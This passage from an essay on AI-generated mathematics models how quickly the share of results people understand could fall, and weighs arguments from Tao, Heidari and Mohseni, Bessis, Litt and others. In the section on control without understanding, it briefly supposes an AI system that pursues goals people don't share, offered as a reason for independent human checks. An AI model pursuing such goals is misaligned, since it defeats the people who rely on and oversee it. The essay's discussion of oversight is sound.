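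Limits on individual authors, such as arXiv's cap of two papers a month, may not control the published total. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the number of mathematics papers not also listed under computer science rose from 3,945 to 8,203. Contaldi attributes two-thirds of this growth to an increase in the number of authors, rather than to a few people submitting many papers. The extra authors alone would have raised the number of papers by about 63 percent. He also found that single-author mathematics papers rose by 70 percent in a year, so more of the new papers have only one person who might be able to explain them.

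Many mathematicians object to withholding results. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which drew on more than 600 survey responses, recommends that AI companies release significant results responsibly and keep human understanding central. In October, Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) shared a later statement by the same group. OpenAI had said it was delaying a release until the Lean version was complete. The group replied that the Lean version was now complete, that understanding should develop in the open, and that no scientific reason for delay remained.

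One recommendation is that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. That would limit production rather than release, and slower production would protect the share. But the limit would have to cover everyone with a capable model, and many universities can afford the few hundred or few thousand dollars that each result costs.

### If people learned faster

The absorption rate *a* could rise every year, for example as AI tutors improve. There is too little evidence to predict how fast, so the table covers several rates of increase. It shows how much of the starting share is left after ten years, again with 4 percent growth in experts.

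| Yearly growth in the absorption rate | Output doubles every two years | Output triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 0.0025% |
| 10% | 12% | 0.0065% |
| 36% | 100% | 0.054% |
| 100% | 100% | 2.6% |

To hold the share steady, people would have to learn 36 percent faster every year in the first scenario and 188 percent faster in the second. Compression could provide part of that increase, because *a* and *q* are multiplied together.

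Reading speed eventually limits how much an expert can learn. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) gives an average of 238 words a minute for English nonfiction. In a working year of 1,800 hours, an expert could read about 26 million words, or 2,570 papers of 10,000 words each. Even if she understood every paper perfectly on a first reading, she would learn only 257 times as many results as the ten assumed so far. Growing output would use up that gain in 16 years or five, depending on the growth rate. After that, she could learn faster only by reading less about each result, which requires compression, or by somehow changing how her brain takes in information.

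### How slowly output would have to respond to effort

All this assumes that output keeps growing quickly, and that is the easiest assumption to attack. With diminishing returns, AI research effort could triple every year without tripling the number of results. As before, let output be proportional to effort raised to a power, here called *λ* (lambda). If effort triples every year, the share holds steady when 3^*λ* equals 1.04, so the break-even value is

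*λ* = ln 1.04 ÷ ln 3 = 0.036.

At that value, doubling the number of results would take about 270 million times the effort. If people also learned 10 percent faster every year, the break-even value would rise to 0.12.

Economists' estimates are much higher. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses 0.75, which Bloom and colleagues assumed, and cites evidence that *λ* is above 0.5. For machines, *λ* may be closer to 1. Adding human researchers appears wasteful partly because the ablest people go into research first, whereas an extra copy of a model is as able as the original.

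However, this *λ* covers only the waste from many researchers working at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse add a second parameter, *β*, for ideas becoming harder to find as technology advances, and set it at 2.4. In the long run, technology then scales with effort raised to the power *λ* ÷ *β*, or about 0.31, which is still almost nine times the break-even value. If effort tripled every year, technology would eventually advance by 41 percent a year, as in the scenario where output doubles every two years. The comparison is loose because the model measures technology by economic productivity, not by the number of results.

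These estimates also come from a period when research effort rose about 23-fold. Nobody knows whether they would hold if it rose 59,049-fold. The economist Phil Trammell suggested an alternative to MacAskill and Moorhouse for research in which many steps must happen one after another. The pace of progress would then grow with the logarithm of effort, so each tripling of effort would add a fixed amount to the pace instead of raising it by a fixed percentage.

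If the yearly number of new results followed that curve and effort tripled every year, output would rise about ninefold in ten years. The share would drop to 16 percent of its starting level by then and to 12 percent after 24 years. It would then slowly recover, because the number of experts would grow by 4 percent a year while output grew by a fixed amount. The share would reach only about 18 percent of its starting level before the number of experts hit the eightfold ceiling, and then it would fall again.

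Some fields may have seen little extra output because their experiments take time. Contaldi compared the number of papers from January to September 2026 with the same months a year earlier, excluding those also listed under computer science. Papers in mathematics grew by 44 percent, theoretical particle physics by 22 percent and experimental particle physics by 11 percent, while papers in quantitative biology fell by 3 percent. If the number of experts in each field grew by 4 percent, the understood share could be rising in quantitative biology while it falls in mathematics.

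### If growth in output stops

Output cannot grow exponentially forever. *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) presents a model in which existing knowledge speeds up the production of new knowledge until resources run short. The limits include energy and, on a planetary scale, Earth's ability to shed the heat from computing.

Those limits may be distant. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, humanity's energy use equals about 0.01 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and people could raise it a hundredfold by capturing the sunlight on less than 2 percent of the oceans or deserts. If efficiency did not improve, output would take 13 years to rise a hundredfold in one scenario and four in the other. AI uses only a small part of today's energy, and chips keep getting more efficient, so output could grow for longer than that.

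The outcome after output stops growing depends on how high output has risen. In the table, output grows for five or ten years and then stays constant, while the number of experts keeps growing by 4 percent a year until it reaches about eight times today's number.

| How output grows before it stops | Total rise in output | Lowest share, compared with the start | Highest share experts can restore |
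|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every two years for 5 years | 5.7-fold | 22% | 100%, after 44 years |
| Doubles every two years for 10 years | 32-fold | 4.6% | 26% |
| Triples every year for 5 years | 243-fold | 0.50% | 3.4% |
| Triples every year for 10 years | 59,049-fold | 0.0025% | 0.014% |

More experts alone can restore the share only in the first row. In the other rows, output would have to fall or people would have to learn far more efficiently. People would at least have time to improve how they learn, because a one-off multiplier keeps its effect once output stops growing. The 300-fold gain would more than offset a 243-fold rise in output.

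### The stock falls later

These calculations concern the flow of new results. To compare the stock, suppose people already understand 100 old results, can learn five new ones in the first year, and forget nothing.

| Years | Flow, output doubling every two years | Stock | Flow, output tripling every year | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 71% | 0.50% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 4.6% | 26% | 0.0025% | 0.037% |

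If output triples, the old results protect the stock share for only a few years, because by then they are a small part of the total.

Forgetting lowers both shares. If one in 40 understood results loses its last expert each year, people have to relearn 2.5 of the 100 old results annually. If relearning a result takes as long as learning a new one, this uses half of their capacity and leaves only the other half for new results.

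### Results that nobody needs to understand

The share could also hold steady if *K* counted only results worth understanding. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that people don't have to scrutinize everything equally, and notes that only 0.1 percent of Wikipedia's articles have "featured" status, which requires rigorous review. It also notes that one senior engineer can check something that 99 other developers then rely on. This is a reason to base redundancy on the number of experts a community needs rather than the number of people who use the result.

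If only one result in 1,000 mattered, experts would need a thousandth of the capacity. But if that proportion stayed the same, growth in output would cancel the reduction in 20 years in the slower scenario and in a little over six in the faster one. The share would stop shrinking only if the number of worthwhile results grew by no more than about 4 percent a year, however many others machines produced. That could happen if most machine output consists of variants. If the knowledge in that output grows by the same amount each year, as Kang and colleagues found for scientific papers, a growing profession can cover a rising share of what is added.

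Counting AI systems as experts would also reverse the conclusion, because *N* would then grow with computing power, as *K* does. But the share would no longer measure what people understand.

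## Whether a falling share matters

The share of results that people understand can fall tenfold while the number they understand doubles. Suppose a field has 1,000 verified results and its experts understand 500 of them. Some years later it has 20,000 and its experts understand 1,000, so the share has fallen from 50 percent to 5 percent.

Neither number measures whether people understand the results they depend on, such as those that engineers use to design bridges. Suppose people depend on 200 results at the start and 400 later. The table gives two possible outcomes.

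| | Start | Later, if experts choose well what to study | Later, if they choose badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified results | 1,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Understood results | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Understood share | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Results people depend on | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Understood results among these | 180 (90%) | 380 (95%) | 120 (30%) |

In the last column, engineers and doctors have switched to machine-made methods that nobody has studied, while experts have worked on famous results with no practical use. The share and the total are the same in both outcomes, but only the first community can explain most of its tools when they fail.

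### Control without understanding

Heidari and Mohseni ask readers to imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains its answers. Most people would use its vaccines, and rightly so. But nobody could say why the vaccines work, or continue the work if the oracle stopped answering.

They give three reasons to want more than the oracle's answers. Understanding is valuable in itself. It also lets a community foresee, diagnose and correct failures, including those of its machines. And it lets a society govern itself, because people can't contest or correct what they don't understand. The second reason holds even if AI systems are more accurate than scientists, since a system with a good record may do worse in a new area or pursue goals that people don't share. To detect either problem, people need a check that doesn't depend entirely on the system.

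Heidari and Mohseni cite a related warning from Evans and Duede's *After science* (2025) that AI lets people control nature faster than they understand it. Suppose an AI system designs a soil bacterium that doubles wheat yields, and nobody knows how it works. If yields collapse ten years later, farmers can stop using the bacterium, but no one can tell them whether the soil will recover.

These arguments are a much stronger case for understanding the results in use than for keeping the share high. Heidari and Mohseni treat the gap between verified and understood results as one indicator of a field's dependence on AI, and leave each field to decide how large a gap to accept.

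A falling share is still a warning sign, because unused results can come into use faster than experts can study them. In the example, 19,600 of the results are not yet in use. If just 2 percent of them came into use in one year, experts would have 392 more results to learn, about as many as people depended on before.

### Delay, trust and forgotten skills

If AI could find a cure years sooner without human researchers, insisting that people lead the work would result in more deaths. Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors may use a treatment as soon as trials show that it works, and scientists can explain it afterward. Their reply answers most of the objection when the treatment already exists.

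It does not help when people's need to understand slows the research. The proposal for such cases is an urgent track, on which researchers may skip the work of understanding if the stakes are exceptional, the people affected or their representatives decide democratically, the researchers disclose what they skipped, and the results get priority for later explanation. A democratic decision may take too long in an emergency, so legislatures would probably have to agree on the terms in advance.

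Heidari and Mohseni also argue that using what nobody understands has a drawback of its own, because people can no longer anticipate and correct the consequences. This is only partly right. Doctors who count side effects can withdraw a harmful drug without knowing why it does harm, but they need to know why to predict which future patients it would hurt.

Some of the harm from delay remains, as Heidari and Mohseni concede, because money spent on explaining old results cannot pay for new ones. If, as estimated earlier for mathematics, a result costs $11,000 to produce and another $18,000 to have two experts understand it, $2.9 million buys either 100 understood results or about 264 that nobody understands.

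Another objection is that scientists have always relied on knowledge they don't have themselves. Heidari and Mohseni accept such reliance when some other person has the understanding. They cite the philosopher Ortmann, who argues that people can rely on AI once they have established that it is reliable. They answer that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but science also aims at understanding. This only restates that understanding matters, which is the point in dispute, so it would not persuade someone who only wants correct answers.

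Their point about new areas is a better reply to Ortmann, because a thousand correct predictions about one kind of crystal may be weak evidence that predictions about another kind will be correct. The reply is weakest in formal mathematics, where a checking program applies the same rules in every subfield, and people can understand the program even if they can't understand the proof.

Critics can also point out that science loses understanding all the time. Few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni answer that earlier tools handled single steps while people judged the results, whereas AI can do the whole job, including the criticism people would use to catch its mistakes. This difference is real and grows as people hand over more of the checking.

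But another part of their answer weakens the case against a falling share. They call understanding a matter of degree and judge a practice by whether it moves a community toward or away from the ability to explain and contest its knowledge. A community that understands twice as many results as before, including 95 percent of those it depends on, has moved toward that ability even if the share of all results it understands fell tenfold.

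### Rules for results that nobody understands yet

Heidari and Mohseni propose four rules for living with the gap.

1. Authors who publish a result found by AI say whether anyone can explain it.
2. An argument that relies on a result nobody understands says so.
3. Funders pay people to explain such results, and institutions give them credit for it.
4. This work starts with results whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, results that many others depend on, and results that affect which goals people should pursue.

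Other people can enforce the first rule, at least roughly, because a reviewer can question an author who claims to understand a result. But nobody can observe whether the author formed an opinion before asking an AI system for one.

The second rule becomes less useful to readers as the share falls. Suppose each new paper relies on three earlier results picked at random. If people understand 95 percent of the literature, about 14 percent of new papers carry a warning. If they understand 5 percent, all but one in 8,000 do, so the warning no longer helps readers tell papers apart. Researchers would probably favor results they understand, so fewer papers would carry the warning in practice, but a useful label would still have to list which results a paper relies on and how heavily.

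The fourth rule becomes more useful as the share falls. If two experts must learn each result and each expert learns ten results a year, learning the 400 results that people depend on would take 80 working years, compared with 4,000 working years for all 20,000 results. But a community can't apply the rule without knowing which results people depend on, and companies may not disclose which ones their products use.

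### What mathematicians want from a proof

Mathematicians were arguing about the purpose of proofs long before AI could write them. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston (1994) held that mathematicians' job is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that counting theorems does not measure how well they do it. He compared counting theorems to the mistake of a beginner who has a computer print the first 10,000 primes and then finds that the list wasn't what he wanted. He also thought the controversy over the four-color theorem arose because people wanted to understand a proof of it, not because many doubted the theorem.

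Thurston was also defending his own work, which readers often forget, as *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out. He was answering Jaffe and Quinn, who had criticized speculative mathematics and cited as an example his geometrization theorem, for which he never published a full proof. They replied in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that understanding comes on many levels and that a mathematician of his extraordinary power should be careful about extrapolating from his own experience to other people's needs.

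Understanding is hard to count because it has many levels. Thurston listed seven ways to think about a derivative, including as a slope, a speed and a rule for manipulating symbols, and recalled absorbing each as something new. Someone who knows only the rule can get correct answers but may not see when to use them.

Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describes understanding as the product of mathematical work and theorems as its residue. Each reader has to rebuild that understanding, so nobody can mass-produce it. He adds that counting the people who have understood an idea measures how often someone passed it on, not how well the community grasps it. The understood share has the same weakness.

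Tao's essay *Mathematics in the age of AI*, based on his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, explains why the number of theorems used to be a fairly good measure of progress. Solving a hard problem usually required a new technique, which attracted students and eventually entered textbooks. Tao expects AI to break this link between proofs and other kinds of progress, because it can produce proofs without those other benefits. He describes a shift from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance", for which journals, prizes and hiring committees are badly prepared.

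Better writing would not fully solve this. Tao argues that a polished text can make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones, whereas readers can often see from a human author's awkward passage where to slow down. He remembers struggling through a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, and such struggles eventually taught him how Bourgain thought.

Tao suggests that authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would consider a proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even if a computer has verified it. By that standard, the Riemann proof was incomplete when Alpöge released it. Heidari and Mohseni would instead add it to the record with a label. Tao's rule gives authors a stronger reason to understand what they publish, while the label lets other people start work on a proof its author cannot explain.

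Bessis objects to unreadable proofs mainly because other mathematicians cannot build on them, even when they are correct, if they can find no idea in them to reuse. Published human proofs contain many errors, but readers can usually fix these because the underlying idea makes sense.

One of Bessis's examples is Math Inc.'s 200,000-line Lean version of Maryna Viazovska's work on packing spheres in eight and 24 dimensions. People already understood her theorems, but the volunteers who maintain Lean's shared library objected to the code because it offered no clear definitions for later work to use, and because the company had taken the credit that might have motivated someone to write a better version. Bessis expects formal mathematics to split into a readable library and an unreadable one, which he calls "Mathslop".

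Seven months before Alpöge's announcement, Bessis imagined an AI company releasing an unintelligible two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He did not expect events to follow that exact scenario, and the real proof was more than eight times as long as the one he imagined.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, describes proofs as a source of both certainty and understanding. It warns that automation could cause a permanent loss of understanding, partly because researchers may favor questions that suit machines over those that experts consider important. It suggests that mathematical organizations require human descriptions of the central arguments in automated proofs. It also asks mathematicians to consider whether preserving their values is worth a delay, for example when only a proprietary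 system can do a task.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, is less worried about a falling share. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) describes his thought experiment about a library in which AI systems have already written every possible proof. Visitors could never prove anything new and could understand only a vanishing fraction of the books. Litt thinks mathematicians would be "unbelievably excited" and get straight to work. He says his own job wouldn't change, because it already consists of trying to understand things.

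The library contains only correct proofs, so Litt's visitors never waste time on wrong ones. In reality, he told Howlett, AI systems that attempted ten research problems in early 2026 also produced thousands of pages of garbage. Formal checking has since made the correct proofs easier to identify, but it does not show which ones are worth a reader's effort.

### When an answer may be enough

For many purposes, people only want the answer. In a LessWrong discussion of Bessis's essay, one reader wrote that anyone offered a provably correct cure for cancer for $5 should take it. The reader added that knowing an answer, or even just that it is provable, can help people find a more enlightening route to it. This happened to Vincent Conitzer, who wrote his two-page proof after an AI system showed him which answer to aim for.

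Bessis accepts part of this argument. He would spend $10 billion on computing to solve the equations for controlling hot plasma if that brought fusion power sooner, even if people had to wait a century or two to understand the solution. He wouldn't say the same about the Riemann hypothesis, because he thinks it is mainly valuable for what people learn by proving it.

Alpöge's 17 million lines came with no readable original, unlike most machine code, which a compiler makes from a program that programmers can usually read. Demanding readable proofs can also seem unfair, because companies rely on machine code that hardly anyone reads, but they usually have the readable program it came from.

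Human proofs do not set a high standard for being widely understood either. Thurston complained that most of the audience at an average mathematics talk gets little of value from it, and that mathematicians often give up on understanding the basic ideas of neighboring subfields. It would be unreasonable to demand that every mathematician be able to follow a machine's proof, but reasonable to ask that a few specialists can, because mathematicians already expect this of one another.

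François Charton, an engineer at the AI company AxiomMath, thinks machines can meet that demand. He argues in Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) that software can translate a Lean proof back into a sketch, lemmas or ordinary language. His company would benefit if he is right. The Riemann proof partly supports his view so far, because people have readable accounts of its later steps but not of the hardest one.

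People can follow some machine proofs without translation. Physics World also describes a solution to a 60-year-old Erdős problem that an amateur, Liam Price, got from GPT-5.4 Pro. The argument took less than a page, and the mathematician Jared Lichtman considered it elegant enough for the imaginary book in which Erdős said God keeps the best proofs. In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample to a geometric conjecture from 1946. Within a week, human researchers had adapted its technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Such results add to what people understand, even if machines also produce many others that lower the share people understand.

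### Disagreements about facts and about values

Litt's optimism depends on people continuing to become mathematicians. The mathematician Timothy Gowers fears that fewer will spend years acquiring deep expertise. He wrote on his blog that within a decade or two there could be an enormous mathematical literature that no human community truly understands. If Gowers is right, the total amount people understand will fall along with the share, and they will be less able to explain what they depend on.

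This disagreement is about facts, and some evidence supports his concern. In one experiment that Heidari and Mohseni cite, people who used AI while learning a new programming library later understood it less well and were worse at finding errors, without saving significant time. But one short programming task is weak evidence about a mathematician's ten years of training. Universities could learn more by testing whether each new group of doctoral students can explain and extend proofs without AI.

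Charton and Bessis also disagree about how much people can learn from a formal proof, which is a factual question. Researchers could give some specialists a machine's translation of a proof and others a human account, then test who can answer objections and solve a related problem. The result might change as translation improves.

Some disagreement would remain even if people could independently confirm that an AI system was reliable and shared their aims. That would meet Ortmann's condition, and Heidari and Mohseni accept that it would weaken the practical need for human checks. But they would still want people to understand the world and decide together what to do in it. They compare this to an election, where announcing a machine's prediction of the winner would not replace the vote, even if the prediction were certain.

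People who share that value can still disagree about how much to give up for it. A patient waiting for a cure and a mathematician who has spent a career on one problem may accept very different delays for the sake of an explanation. Bessis himself makes a different trade-off for fusion power than for the Riemann hypothesis.

Some mathematicians would also miss the act of discovery, even if they fully understood the results. Kirwin Hampshire is not consoled by the idea that people can still study and teach proofs found by machines. He wrote in his newsletter that creating new mathematics is one way people have encountered the divine, The Decoder reports. He also imagines a library that holds every possible masterpiece and asks why anyone would make an author keep writing there. Litt would happily spend his life reading in such a library, but Hampshire would not, even if both understood every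 book.
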